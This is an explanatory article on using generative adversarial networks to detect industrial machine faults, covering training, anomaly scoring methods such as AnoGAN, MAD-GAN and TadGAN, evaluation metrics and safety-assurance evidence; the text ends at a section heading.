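# Generative adversarial networks for detecting industrial faults: how they work and how well they have been tested

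## Machine monitoring, GANs and safety assurance

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces synthetic data, and the other learns to tell it from real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tested it on small images of digits, faces and objects. Engineers have since applied it to vibration, temperature and other sensor readings from industrial machines, hoping to detect defects before something breaks.

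Industrial fault detection is part of condition monitoring. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2012), the field's vocabulary standard, defines condition monitoring as collecting and processing data that indicate the state of a machine over time. Most condition monitoring is used to plan maintenance. It becomes a matter of safety assurance when someone relies on the monitor to keep people from harm. The plant's owner then needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

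### Faults, anomalies and the missing examples

A water pump might have three sensors, which measure bearing vibration, bearing temperature and shaft speed. A monitor divides the readings into short windows of fixed length, such as one minute, and assesses each window as a whole.

If the pump's bearing starts to wear, the pump has a fault, which ISO defines as a condition in which a part degrades or behaves abnormally and may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the machine stops being able to do its job, so the pump can run for weeks with a fault and no failure. An anomaly is a pattern in the data. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) describes anomalies as patterns that do not fit a well-defined notion of normal behaviour, and these can appear whether or not anything is broken.

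The worn bearing vibrates more and runs hotter, so the fault comes with an anomaly, but one often occurs without the other. If the operators run the pump for an afternoon at a speed it has never had before, the readings will be unusual even though the machine is healthy; ISO's vocabulary expressly excludes planned actions from the definition of a fault. A hairline crack in the impeller is a fault, but it may change none of the three signals, leaving no anomaly for any method to find. A loose temperature sensor also produces an anomaly, but the fault is in the sensor.

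Anomaly detection flags a window of data as unusual, while fault diagnosis identifies the cause, such as bearing wear, a misaligned shaft or a loose sensor. A detector can learn from normal operation alone, but a diagnostic classifier usually needs labelled examples of each fault. The diagnostic procedure in a later standard (ISO, 2025) also separates the two tasks, validating the anomaly before moving on to data collection, analysis and hypotheses about the cause.

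Engineers had fault-detection tools long before neural networks. A fixed limit raises an alarm when a reading passes a set value, such as a bearing temperature of 90 °C. A control chart compares a reading with its past average and spread, and flags points or runs of points that chance would rarely produce. Principal component analysis finds the few linear combinations of sensor readings that account for most of the variation in normal data, and flags data that those combinations reproduce badly.

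These tools need little computing power and are fairly easy to explain, but they struggle when the relation between sensors is not a straight line. The pump may normally vibrate at 4 mm/s near a resonance at 2,000 revolutions per minute and at 2 mm/s at speeds on either side, so 4 mm/s is harmless at one speed and a warning at another. A fixed vibration limit cannot separate the two cases, and a straight line cannot describe how vibration rises and then falls as speed increases. A neural network can learn such a pattern from data. Even so, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring*, a review largely favourable to the newer methods, that traditional signal processing may remain the better choice where computing power is limited or engineers need to interpret the result.

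Plants rarely have enough faulty windows to train a network on thousands of both healthy and faulty examples. Fink, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the main reason in *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning*, a review with co-authors from GE Aviation, Alstom, Dutch Railways and Airbus. Faults are rare in safety-critical systems, and operators replace or refurbish parts before they wear out, so the record stops before the fault would have appeared. In power and railway systems, a limited training period may contain no faults, according to *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2024).

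*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, von Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) describes further obstacles in manufacturing. Labelling can require skilled staff or special equipment. Some quality tests destroy the product, so manufacturers can run them on only a few items. Engineers can damage parts on purpose, but the damage may not resemble what arises naturally, and they can only imitate defects they already know about. The paper also lists a public dataset from a Bosch production line, which has 1,183,747 examples and an anomaly rate of 0.6%. Data from a single industrial installation can contain even fewer anomalies. The data used in *Improving Anomaly Detection in Industrial Time Series* (2025) cover 70 variables, and the 448-day test period contains one confirmed anomaly, which lasted seven days.

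Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on simulated data, with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Below about 20 faulty examples, methods that ignore the labels did best. At around 30 to 50, methods that use the labels improved sharply. Adding healthy examples made little difference in most cases. The data were artificial clusters with two or ten features, so the exact numbers may not hold for a real machine such as a pump. Still, the results explain why someone with 15 faulty examples would want to get to 50 without waiting for more faults to occur.

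A generative model, which learns to produce new data resembling its training data, can help with the shortage in two ways. Engineers can train it only on normal operation and flag data that does not fit the learned pattern, or they can use it to make synthetic fault data for training a classifier. Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection*, reviewed 128 papers and found that most used GANs to learn the pattern of the data. They attributed this to the modest improvements that papers reported from adding synthetic examples. Their sample is only a rough guide to industry, because its largest fields were medicine, surveillance and network intrusion, and half of the techniques worked on images.

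GANs in particular attracted attention because engineers can use them without first guessing the shape of the data. Fink and colleagues point out that with an older generative method such as a Gaussian mixture, the engineer has to assume that the data fall into a known number of bell-shaped clusters.

### The generator and the discriminator

For the pump, the generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a synthetic window, which is a minute of made-up vibration, temperature and speed readings. The possible lists z make up the latent space, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the windows. The discriminator D takes a window and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve.

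Their objective puts the contest into one line:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real window, and E is an average, over real windows in the first term and over random draws of z in the second. Both logarithms are of numbers no greater than 1, so V cannot exceed zero. If the discriminator gives every real window 0.9 and every synthetic one 0.1, V is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and gives every window 0.5, V is about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's parameters to lower it. The generator can affect only the second term, because it does not change the real windows.

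In each round of training, the program draws a batch of random lists, which the generator turns into synthetic windows, and an equally large batch of real windows from the pump's record. The discriminator scores both batches. The program then uses backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each parameter of a network affects its result, to find which changes to the discriminator would raise V, and makes a small change in that direction. Next, it passes a fresh batch of random lists through both networks and adjusts only the generator, so that the discriminator scores the synthetic windows as more likely to be real. The method allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which requires the least computation.

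In practice they recommend changing the generator's objective. Early in training the synthetic windows are so poor that D(G(z)) is close to zero, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. A small improvement in the generator then barely changes the objective, so training has only a weak gradient to follow. Training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead keeps the same fixed point but gives a much steeper slope when the generator is bad.

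For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) is the density of real windows at x and p_g(x) is the density of synthetic ones. At the resting point, the generator matches the real data perfectly, so this output is ½ everywhere and V equals −log 4, the −1.39 of the undecided discriminator above. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks meet neither condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that such networks lack theoretical guarantees.

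The proof determines the best discriminator only where real or synthetic data occur. If the pump was healthy throughout the training record, windows from a worn bearing may lie outside that region, and the theory gives no reason to expect the discriminator to score them low. It has learned to separate real data from synthetic data rather than healthy bearings from worn ones, so methods that score anomalies with a GAN usually do not rely on the discriminator's output alone.

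Autoencoders and diffusion models are alternatives to GANs for the same work. An autoencoder compresses each window to a few numbers and rebuilds it. A large reconstruction error (the gap between the window and its rebuilt version) marks the window as unusual. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to the data step by step, and can then turn pure noise into a new window. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, unstable training is the GAN's main weakness. Diffusion models train more steadily but typically need 500 to 1,000 noise steps.

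### Counting right and wrong flags

Whatever network it uses, the monitor gives each window an anomaly score and flags the windows that score above a threshold. Suppose it scores 10,000 one-minute windows from the pump, about a week of operation, and 100 of them are actually anomalous.

| | Anomalous windows | Normal windows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
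| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all windows that are anomalous, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of anomalous windows that the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal windows that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that are anomalous, 80 of 278, or only 29%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.42 here. Accuracy, the share of all windows that the monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless at this prevalence because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

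Seven in ten of the monitor's flags are wrong, even with a false alarm rate of only 2%, because there are 99 normal windows for every anomalous one. A small share of the normal windows therefore outnumbers a large share of the anomalies. If 1,000 of 10,000 test windows were anomalous, the same monitor, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would flag 800 anomalies and 180 normal windows. Its precision would rise to 82% and its F1 to 0.81 only because anomalies were more common in the test data.

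Test sets often have far more anomalies than data from a working machine. In *CARE to Compare*, Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) assembled 89 years of operating data from 36 wind turbines into 95 series, 44 of which contain a labelled anomaly that led up to a fault. They deliberately balanced the collection to test detectors on normal behaviour as well as on faults. It is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but a precision figure from it would not carry over to a turbine that is healthy nearly all year. Gück and colleagues also object to relying on F1 alone, because it does not count the normal windows that a detector correctly classifies as normal (the 9,702 in the table). On purely normal data, a detector with one false alarm gets the same F1 score as a detector with a thousand.

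### Advice, alarm and shutdown

Whether 29% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag.

The lowest-risk use of a monitor is to advise the maintenance department. A flag puts a pump on a planner's list, and a technician inspects the bearing. If the flag is false, the plant loses an hour of the technician's time. If the monitor misses wear, the scheduled overhaul and the old fixed limits are still in place. The evidence can therefore be fairly modest. It should show that the flags are right often enough on the plant's own machines to justify the inspections. False alarms still do harm because, as Fink and colleagues note, they reduce a model's credibility. A planner who stops trusting the list gets no benefit from its correct entries.

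A control-room alarm has to do more than detect a fault. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former UK safety inspector, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a person to respond. The UK's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A high anomaly score alone meets neither requirement. It does not show the operator whether to slow the pump, start the standby or carry on, and recall measured over windows does not show whether the first flag came two hours or two minutes before the failure. Evidence that a detector works as an alarm has to cover timing and the operator's response as well as detection.

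The operator can also fail. Where a safety function (an action the plant relies on to keep risk acceptable) depends on someone acting, HSE counts that person as part of the safety system. It typically assumes that the person will fail on one demand in ten in a well-designed system, and at best one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The alarm hardware and software must have matching integrity. If a monitor gave timely warning of 95 dangerous faults in 100, and the operator then acted correctly nine times in ten, 14 or 15 of the 100 faults would still not get a timely and correct response.

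Automatic shutdown removes the operator, who was the last person able to notice that a flag makes no sense. The inspector's own principle at Human Factors 101 was that safety against major hazards must not depend on a human response to an alarm, so automatic protection has to cover those hazards. If the detector misses a fault, a dangerous pump keeps running, while a false alarm stops a healthy pump, which can create a hazard of its own if that pump supplies cooling water. The evidence therefore has to bound both error rates, at every speed and load the pump will see and for faults absent from the training record. It also has to stay valid after installation. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists models that drift over time and bypasses of safety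 processes among the risks that owners must manage.

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one dangerous fault in ten, an engineer must test it on 29 independent faults with no misses. To claim that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, the engineer needs 299. The installation in *Improving Anomaly Detection in Industrial Time Series* recorded only one confirmed anomaly in 448 days.

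## How a GAN scores sensor data for anomalies

The discriminator's output alone is a poor indicator of faults, so most GAN detectors rely on the generator. If engineers train the GAN only on readings from a healthy pump, the generator should be able to closely imitate any window of healthy readings, but not a window from a pump with a worn bearing. The detector finds the closest imitation it can of the window being tested and scores the window by how much the two differ.

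This works only if the generator can reproduce nearly everything that a healthy pump does and little of what a faulty one does. Training encourages it to reproduce healthy behaviour, but because the data contains no faulty windows, it is never penalised for reproducing faulty behaviour too. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *MTS-DVGAN* that some anomalies are so close to normal data that a model reconstructs them well, which keeps their scores low.

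### AnoGAN and the latent search

Di Mattia and colleagues credit AnoGAN as the first anomaly detector to use a GAN. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues described it for medical imaging in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (2017). They trained an ordinary GAN on retinal scans from healthy people, then froze both networks.

A generator runs in one direction only, from a list of random numbers z to an image. To score a new image, AnoGAN has to find the z whose output comes closest to it, and no formula gives the answer. The program starts from a random z, generates an image and measures the mismatch. During training, backpropagation gives the effect of each network parameter; here it gives the effect of each number in z. The program nudges every number in the direction that reduces the mismatch, generates a new image and repeats the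 process, 500 times in all. The final list is z*, and the anomaly score is

A(x) = (1 − λ)·R(x) + λ·F(x)

R(x), the residual, is the sum of the absolute differences between the image x and its closest match G(z*). F(x), the feature term, is the sum of the differences between the values the two images produce in one of the discriminator's inner layers. This comparison, called feature matching, can detect a change in texture or rhythm that barely alters the image's individual values. When λ is 0.1, the residual has nine times the weight of the feature term. Both terms grow as the image becomes more unusual.

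AnoGAN reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.89 on retinal scans, so a randomly chosen diseased image would score higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 89% of the time.

Engineers still use almost the same method for sensor data, with a window of readings in place of the image. In *Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Orvati Nia, Salehi and Peeples (2026) applied it to hourly electricity readings from 406 buildings, using 60-hour windows, a λ of 0.1 and a 300-step search. Their detector reached an F1 of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.83. An earlier GAN with the same kind of search reached an F1 of 0.67 on the same windows, so the choice of network made a large difference.

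The F1 of 0.89 is also partly due to how common anomalies were in the test data. A 60-hour window counted as anomalous if at least one hour in it was. The published precision (0.88), recall (0.89) and false alarm rate (0.10) imply that about 45% of the test windows were anomalous. If only 1% had been, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of about 8%.

### MAD-GAN and many sensors at once

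*MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to plants with dozens of sensors. Its main test bed was SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water treatment plant whose 51 sensors and actuators record a value every second.

The program first cuts the record into overlapping windows. Li and colleagues tried window lengths from 30 to 300 seconds and moved the window forward ten seconds at a time. With 30-second windows, nearly every moment therefore falls in three of them. Each window contains readings from all the sensors, so the GAN can learn how they vary together, as the pump's vibration does with its speed.

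Both networks are recurrent: they process a window one time step after another and carry a memory forward. They are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which have gates that control what stays in memory and what is discarded. Because they are sensitive to order, their output can depend on whether a bearing heats up before or after its vibration rises.

The generator had three LSTM layers, the discriminator had one, and the latent space had 15 dimensions. To save computation, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce SWaT's 51 variables to five components, which retained more than 99.5% of the variation. They trained the GAN on seven days of normal operation, leaving out the first six hours, when the plant was still settling.

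To score a new window, the program searches the latent space by gradient descent, as AnoGAN does. It minimises 1 minus the similarity between the new window and the generated one, and Li and colleagues suggest covariance as a simple measure of similarity. Covariance ignores a constant offset, so a search using covariance alone could settle on a generated window with the right shape but at the wrong level.

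Once the search ends, the program computes a residual for each time step t, adding up the absolute differences over all the sensors:

Res_t = Σ |actual reading − generated reading|

It then combines the residual with the discriminator's output:

L_t = λ·Res_t + (1 − λ)·D_t

Each moment gets one value of L from every window that contains it, and its final score is the average of those values. Li and colleagues call this score the DR-score, for discrimination and reconstruction.

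The formula for L has a sign problem. D is close to 1 when a window looks real and close to 0 when it looks synthetic. As a window becomes more abnormal, the residual therefore rises while D falls, and the two changes offset each other when the terms are added. The rule for raising a flag does not fix this. Li and colleagues flag a moment when the cross-entropy between its score and 1 exceeds a limit. That cross-entropy is normally −log of the score, which rises as the score falls. A lower D then makes a flag more likely, as it should, but a larger residual makes one less likely.

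The sensible reading is that D stands for a loss, a quantity that grows as the window looks less real. Li and colleagues themselves call it the discrimination loss, and AnoGAN's feature term behaves that way. The simplest repair is to replace D with 1 − D:

L_t = λ·Res_t + (1 − λ)·(1 − D_t)

*Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains the same combination in an earlier version of the method. Both papers also give the generator's loss as the logarithm of a negative number, so the mistake is probably in the notation and not in the code that produced the results.

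### A worked example

Suppose the pump's bearing is wearing. The detector is scoring one second of a 30-second window, with each sensor's readings scaled to between 0 and 1. The search has found the closest window the generator can produce.

| | Vibration | Temperature | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reading | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Closest generated reading | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Absolute difference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

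The residual is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.00 = 0.40. The discriminator gives the window 0.3, so it looks more synthetic than real. With λ at 0.5, the corrected score is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.55. If this second scores 0.61 and 0.49 in the other two windows that contain it, its average score is also 0.55.

A second from a healthy afternoon might have a residual of 0.05 and a discriminator output of 0.9.

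| | Healthy pump | Worn bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Discriminator output | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Score with D as printed | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| Score with 1 − D | 0.075 | 0.55 |

With the formula as printed, the healthy pump gets the higher score.

Three-quarters of the worn bearing's residual comes from the vibration sensor, so a technician can start looking there. An engineer who first condenses the sensors into principal components, as Li and colleagues did, loses that direct breakdown because each component mixes several sensors. Using more sensors also creates a problem of scale that the example doesn't show. The residual is a sum over sensors, so with 51 of them it could easily reach 5 or 10, while D never exceeds 1. The same λ would then give the discriminator almost no influence.

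### What MAD-GAN achieved

MAD-GAN's best F1 on SWaT was 0.77, with 99% precision and 64% recall. An autoencoder scored 0.61 and principal component analysis 0.23. On WADI, a water distribution test bed with 103 variables, MAD-GAN's best F1 was 0.37 and the autoencoder's was 0.34. Li and colleagues write in their discussion of SWaT that MAD-GAN achieved both precision and recall of nearly 100%, but in their results table it came close to 100% recall only at a setting that produced far more false alarms.

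The 0.77 is also the highest F1 that Li and colleagues got from many attempts with different window lengths and other settings. When they tested different numbers of principal components on SWaT with 30-second windows, F1 was between 0.22 and 0.37. Recall varied widely from one round of training to the next, which they took as a sign of instability.

The anomalies in both test beds were staged attacks. In one, the attacker falsified a tank level so that the controller stopped a pump. A detector that flags such an abrupt change may still miss a bearing that wears out over months.

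### An encoder in place of the search

The latent search is slow because the program restarts it for every window, and each step runs the generator and then backpropagates through it. The smart-meter test had about 30,000 windows at 300 steps each, or roughly nine million steps in total. Orvati Nia and colleagues list this slowness among the method's limitations.

In *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (2018), Zenati, Foo and colleagues replaced the search with an encoder, a third network that maps a window directly to a latent list. On small images of digits, AnoGAN took 6,657 milliseconds per batch and their method took 8. A delay of several seconds would hardly matter for one pump with one-minute windows, but it becomes a problem when one computer has to watch hundreds of machines or score a long archive. In a follow-up paper, *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018), the group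 described the search as impractical for large datasets and real-time use.

The design is a bidirectional GAN. The discriminator receives pairs of a window and a latent list. A real pair contains a window from the pump and the list the encoder produces from it, while a synthetic pair contains a random list and the window the generator produces from it. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart, and training adjusts the encoder and generator together to make that harder. If the two kinds became indistinguishable, the encoder and generator would be inverses, so encoding a window and decoding the result would return the original. In practice, the decoded window only approximates the original.

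The score again adds a reconstruction term and a discriminator term, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Zenati and colleagues tried two versions of the discriminator term, and in both a higher value indicates a more anomalous window. They used either the feature-matching difference or the cross-entropy loss −log D, which rises as the discriminator gives the window a lower probability of being real. Feature matching did better on the digits, while cross-entropy did better on records of network traffic, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.91.

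An encoder adds its own source of error. If it maps a healthy window to an unsuitable list of numbers, the reconstruction will be poor and the score high, even though the generator could have produced a good match from another list. Zenati and colleagues left the effect of encoder accuracy on detection to future work.

GANomaly (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018), which was designed for images such as X-ray scans of baggage, calculates the anomaly score differently. An encoder compresses the input into a short code, a decoder rebuilds the input from that code, and a second encoder compresses the rebuilt version into a second code. The anomaly score is the distance between the two codes.

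For the pump, the first encoder might turn a worn-bearing window into the code (0.8, 0.3). The decoder has learned to reconstruct only healthy windows, so it leaves out the extra vibration. The second encoder then produces (0.4, 0.3), and the score is 0.4. A healthy window would be almost unchanged after encoding and decoding, so its score would be near zero.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

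- The adversarial loss is the feature-matching difference between the input and its rebuilt version.
- The contextual loss is the direct difference between the two.
- The encoder loss is the distance between the two codes.

The design relies on Akcay and colleagues' stated hypothesis that the first encoder registers an abnormality even though the decoder cannot reproduce it. If the first encoder discards the signs of a cracked impeller, both codes will look healthy and the score will stay low. The published procedure also rescales every score using the lowest and highest scores in the whole test set, but a monitor on a running machine does not have future scores, so it would have to take those limits from past data.

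### TadGAN's encoder, decoder and critics

*TadGAN* (Geiger, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extended the use of an encoder to time series, with a system of four networks. An encoder, Enc, turns a window into a latent list, and a decoder, G, turns a latent list into a window. One critic, C_x, compares real windows with windows that G makes from random lists. The other, C_z, compares random lists with the lists that Enc makes from real windows, which encourages Enc to stay in the part of the latent space that G has learned to decode.

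A critic is a discriminator that trains with the Wasserstein loss. Geiger and colleagues chose this loss to reduce mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. For windows, it is

V_X = E[C_x(x)] − E[C_x(G(z))]

As before, E is an average. The critic outputs a number with no upper or lower limit, unlike the original discriminator, which outputs a probability. If the critic's outputs average 2.0 for real windows and −1.0 for synthetic ones, V_X is 3.0. Training adjusts the critic to widen this gap and the decoder to close it.

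The method limits the critic's slope because the critic could otherwise widen the gap without limit just by scaling up its scores. Moving a window by a given distance can then change its score by no more than that distance. Under this limit, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn the synthetic data into the real data. This distance shrinks as the synthetic windows improve, even when they barely overlap with the real ones, so the decoder gets a useful gradient. A gradient penalty enforces the limit approximately by adding to the critic's loss whenever its slope departs from 1. The second critic has a matching loss, V_Z, for latent lists.

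These two losses make the decoder's windows realistic in general, but they do not tie a particular window to its own reconstruction. The encoder could send a window recorded at 1,500 revolutions per minute to a list that G turns into a perfectly realistic window at 2,000. The cycle-consistency loss penalises that mismatch:

V_L2 = E[‖x − G(Enc(x))‖]

The double bars denote the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Geiger and colleagues preferred it to a sum of absolute differences because squaring gives more weight to extreme values. They also tried enforcing the loop in the other direction, from a latent list to a window and back, and saw no improvement. The full objective is the sum of V_X, V_Z and V_L2. Training adjusts the critics to raise it and the encoder and decoder to lower it.

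### From reconstruction to score

TadGAN's windows are 100 time steps long and move forward one step at a time, so most time steps fall in 100 windows and get 100 reconstructed values. The program takes the median of these values, then measures the error in one of three ways.

The point-wise difference is the absolute gap between the actual and reconstructed values at one moment. The area difference is the absolute value of the average signed gap over a short stretch. If the pump's temperature reading jitters between 0.3 above its reconstruction at one step and 0.3 below at the next, the point-wise difference is 0.3 at each step, but the area difference is about zero because the gaps cancel. If the reading is instead a steady 0.2 too high, both measures give 0.2. The point-wise difference is therefore larger for the jitter, while the area difference is larger for the steady offset, which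 makes it better suited to detecting slow overheating.

The third measure, dynamic time warping, stretches and compresses the time axis to align the two curves as closely as possible before comparing them. If a valve opens two seconds later than in the reconstruction, the point-wise error jumps for those two seconds, but the warped distance stays small. This avoids false alarms over harmless shifts in timing, but it could also hide a delay caused by a sticking valve.

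The error and the critic's output are on different scales, so Geiger and colleagues convert each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its average. They state that larger z-scores indicate anomalies, which is true of the error. The critic's output is higher for windows that look more real, so its z-score needs its sign flipped.

Take the worn bearing again, with its residual of 0.40. If errors in the pump's record average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the error's z-score is 3. If the critic's outputs average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and this window gets 0.4, the critic's z-score is −2, or 2 after the flip. TadGAN combines the two in one of two ways:

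- The weighted sum is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. Without the flip, it would be only 0.5.
- The product is 3 × 2 = 6. Without the flip, it would be −6, and the worn bearing would rank among the most normal windows in the record.

Multiplying the two z-scores favors windows that look suspicious on both measures. A window with an error z-score of 3 and a critic z-score of 0 gets 1.5 from the weighted sum but 0 from the product. However, a very ordinary window with z-scores of −2 and −2 gets a product of +4, the same as a suspicious window with z-scores of 2 and 2. To prevent this, an engineer has to shift or clip the z-scores so that none is negative before multiplying them.

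### TadGAN's results

Geiger and colleagues tested TadGAN on 11 datasets with 492 signals and 2,349 labelled anomalies. The data came from NASA spacecraft, Yahoo's computing systems and the Numenta benchmark, which includes road traffic and counts of tweets. Several of the datasets were synthetic. The detector handled one signal at a time. They counted a labelled anomaly as found if any flagged stretch overlapped it, so TadGAN's F1 scores are not comparable with MAD-GAN's on SWaT, where each moment counted separately.

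TadGAN had a reported mean F1 of 0.700, compared with 0.623 for an LSTM that predicts the next reading and 0.599 for ARIMA, a statistical forecasting model from the 1970s. MAD-GAN scored 0.35 and did worse than ARIMA on all 11 datasets.

They also compared different versions of the score. The table gives the mean F1 of each version over the same datasets.

| Error measure | Error only | Sum with critic | Product with critic |
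|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise difference | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Area difference | 0.602 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.629 |

The critic alone had a mean score of 0.290. It scored 0.672 on one of the spacecraft datasets but zero on a set of online advertising data. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the critic behaves unpredictably on anomalies because it has only learned to distinguish real windows from generated ones. Adding the critic to the reconstruction error raised the mean score in every case, but by at most 0.023.

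None of these versions reaches 0.700. TadGAN's headline figures match the best version for each dataset. Six different versions were best on at least one dataset, including the product with the area difference and the point-wise error alone. Nobody could pick the best version for each dataset without first seeing the labels. The 11 headline figures also average 0.693, slightly below the published mean. The best single version, at 0.629, beat ARIMA by 0.030 and the LSTM by 0.006. It outscored ARIMA on six datasets and lost on five, including all four from Yahoo. These results give an engineer who must pick one version in advance little reason to expect much more from TadGAN than from a simple forecasting model.

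### Newer designs

Diffusion models are now also used to detect anomalies, and *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) describes them as a particularly powerful family for time series. A diffusion detector adds noise to a window of data, then removes it with a network that has learned only from normal data. The noise blurs anything unusual, the network fills in something normal, and the difference from the original gives the score. Too little noise leaves the anomaly in place, while too much slows the process and can spoil the reconstruction.

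Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using DiffGAN Model*, used a GAN to make that choice for each window. Their generator starts from the actual window instead of random numbers and produces a noisy version of it. The discriminator estimates the probability that this version is pure noise, and the program converts that probability into a number of denoising steps. If the maximum is 100 steps, a probability of 0.2 gives 20 steps. A diffusion network trained beforehand carries out those steps, and the anomaly score is the squared difference between the result and the original window. The discriminator's output is not directly part of the score, so the sign problem does not arise.

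On data with isolated extreme values, DiffGAN reached an F1 of 0.89 and TadGAN 0.83. On data with values that were unusual only in their context, DiffGAN scored 0.75 and TadGAN 0.67. Wu and Zhang attribute TadGAN's weaker results to reconstructions that are too smooth to follow real jumps in the data, which leads to false alarms. DiffGAN's advantage over other diffusion methods was much smaller. A plain diffusion model with 20 steps scored 0.88 on the extreme values, and a combination of diffusion and an autoencoder scored slightly higher than DiffGAN on the contextual ones. All five datasets were synthetic, with anomalies in only one of five variables, so the comparison did not include the noise and changing loads of a real machine.

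Other researchers have kept the GAN but changed its parts. *STGAD*, from 2026, puts a Transformer, a network that can relate any moment in a window directly to any other, inside a Wasserstein critic. It combines the critic's output with a residual from comparing the window with generated samples. *STGAD* reports strong results on five benchmarks, including SWaT. The method also indicates which variables contributed to an alarm, and it is intended for offline analysis and near-real-time monitoring.

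## How GAN training fails and what the detector then misses

All of these detectors depend on how well the GAN was trained. They raise false alarms when the generator cannot reproduce some healthy windows, and they miss faults when it can reproduce faulty ones.

### Mode collapse

Goodfellow and colleagues warned that if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it may turn many different random lists into the same output, a failure called mode collapse. Geiger and colleagues explain that training rewards the generator for repeating outputs that already pass as real and does little to encourage new ones.

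A generator loses rare states most easily because omitting them barely changes the training objective, V. Suppose that 95% of the pump's healthy windows come from steady running and 5% from start-up, and that a collapsed generator imitates steady running perfectly but never produces a start-up. Against the best possible discriminator, V is then −1.35, compared with −1.39 for a generator that covers both states and 0 for the worst possible generator. Omitting start-up therefore raises V by only about 2.5% of the range between the best and worst generators.

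This failure does much more harm to a detector. On the 0-to-1 scale of the earlier example, a start-up window might have a vibration of 0.50, a temperature of 0.20 and a speed of 0.25. If the closest window the generator can produce has values of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, the residual is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.65. The worn bearing's residual was 0.40, so the detector rates a healthy start-up as more abnormal than a real fault.

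In the earlier table of 10,000 windows, 5% of the normal windows is 495. If the monitor flagged all 495 in addition to its 198 existing false alarms, its precision would fall from 29% to 10%. An engineer could stop the start-up alarms by raising the threshold above 0.65, but the monitor would then miss the worn bearing.

A generator can have the same gap without mode collapse if its training data omit an operating state. Li and colleagues left the plants' first six hours out of MAD-GAN's training data, so their detector was never trained on a start-up and may well flag the next one as anomalous.

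The Wasserstein loss is the usual remedy for collapse. Lu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MIM-GAN-based Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series Data*, instead replace the logarithms in the objective with exponentials and offer a proof that this prevents collapse. With the best discriminator, their generator maximises the overlap ∫√(p_data·p_G) dx, which is largest when synthetic and real data match. The original objective is also at its best only when they match, so the proof does not show that training will avoid collapse. In the pump example, the overlap is √0.95, or about 0.975, for the collapsed generator and 1 for the complete one, so the penalty for omitting start-up is again about 2.5%. Lu and colleagues report better precision, recall and F1 than existing GAN detectors, so the change may still help in practice.

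### Choosing when to stop training

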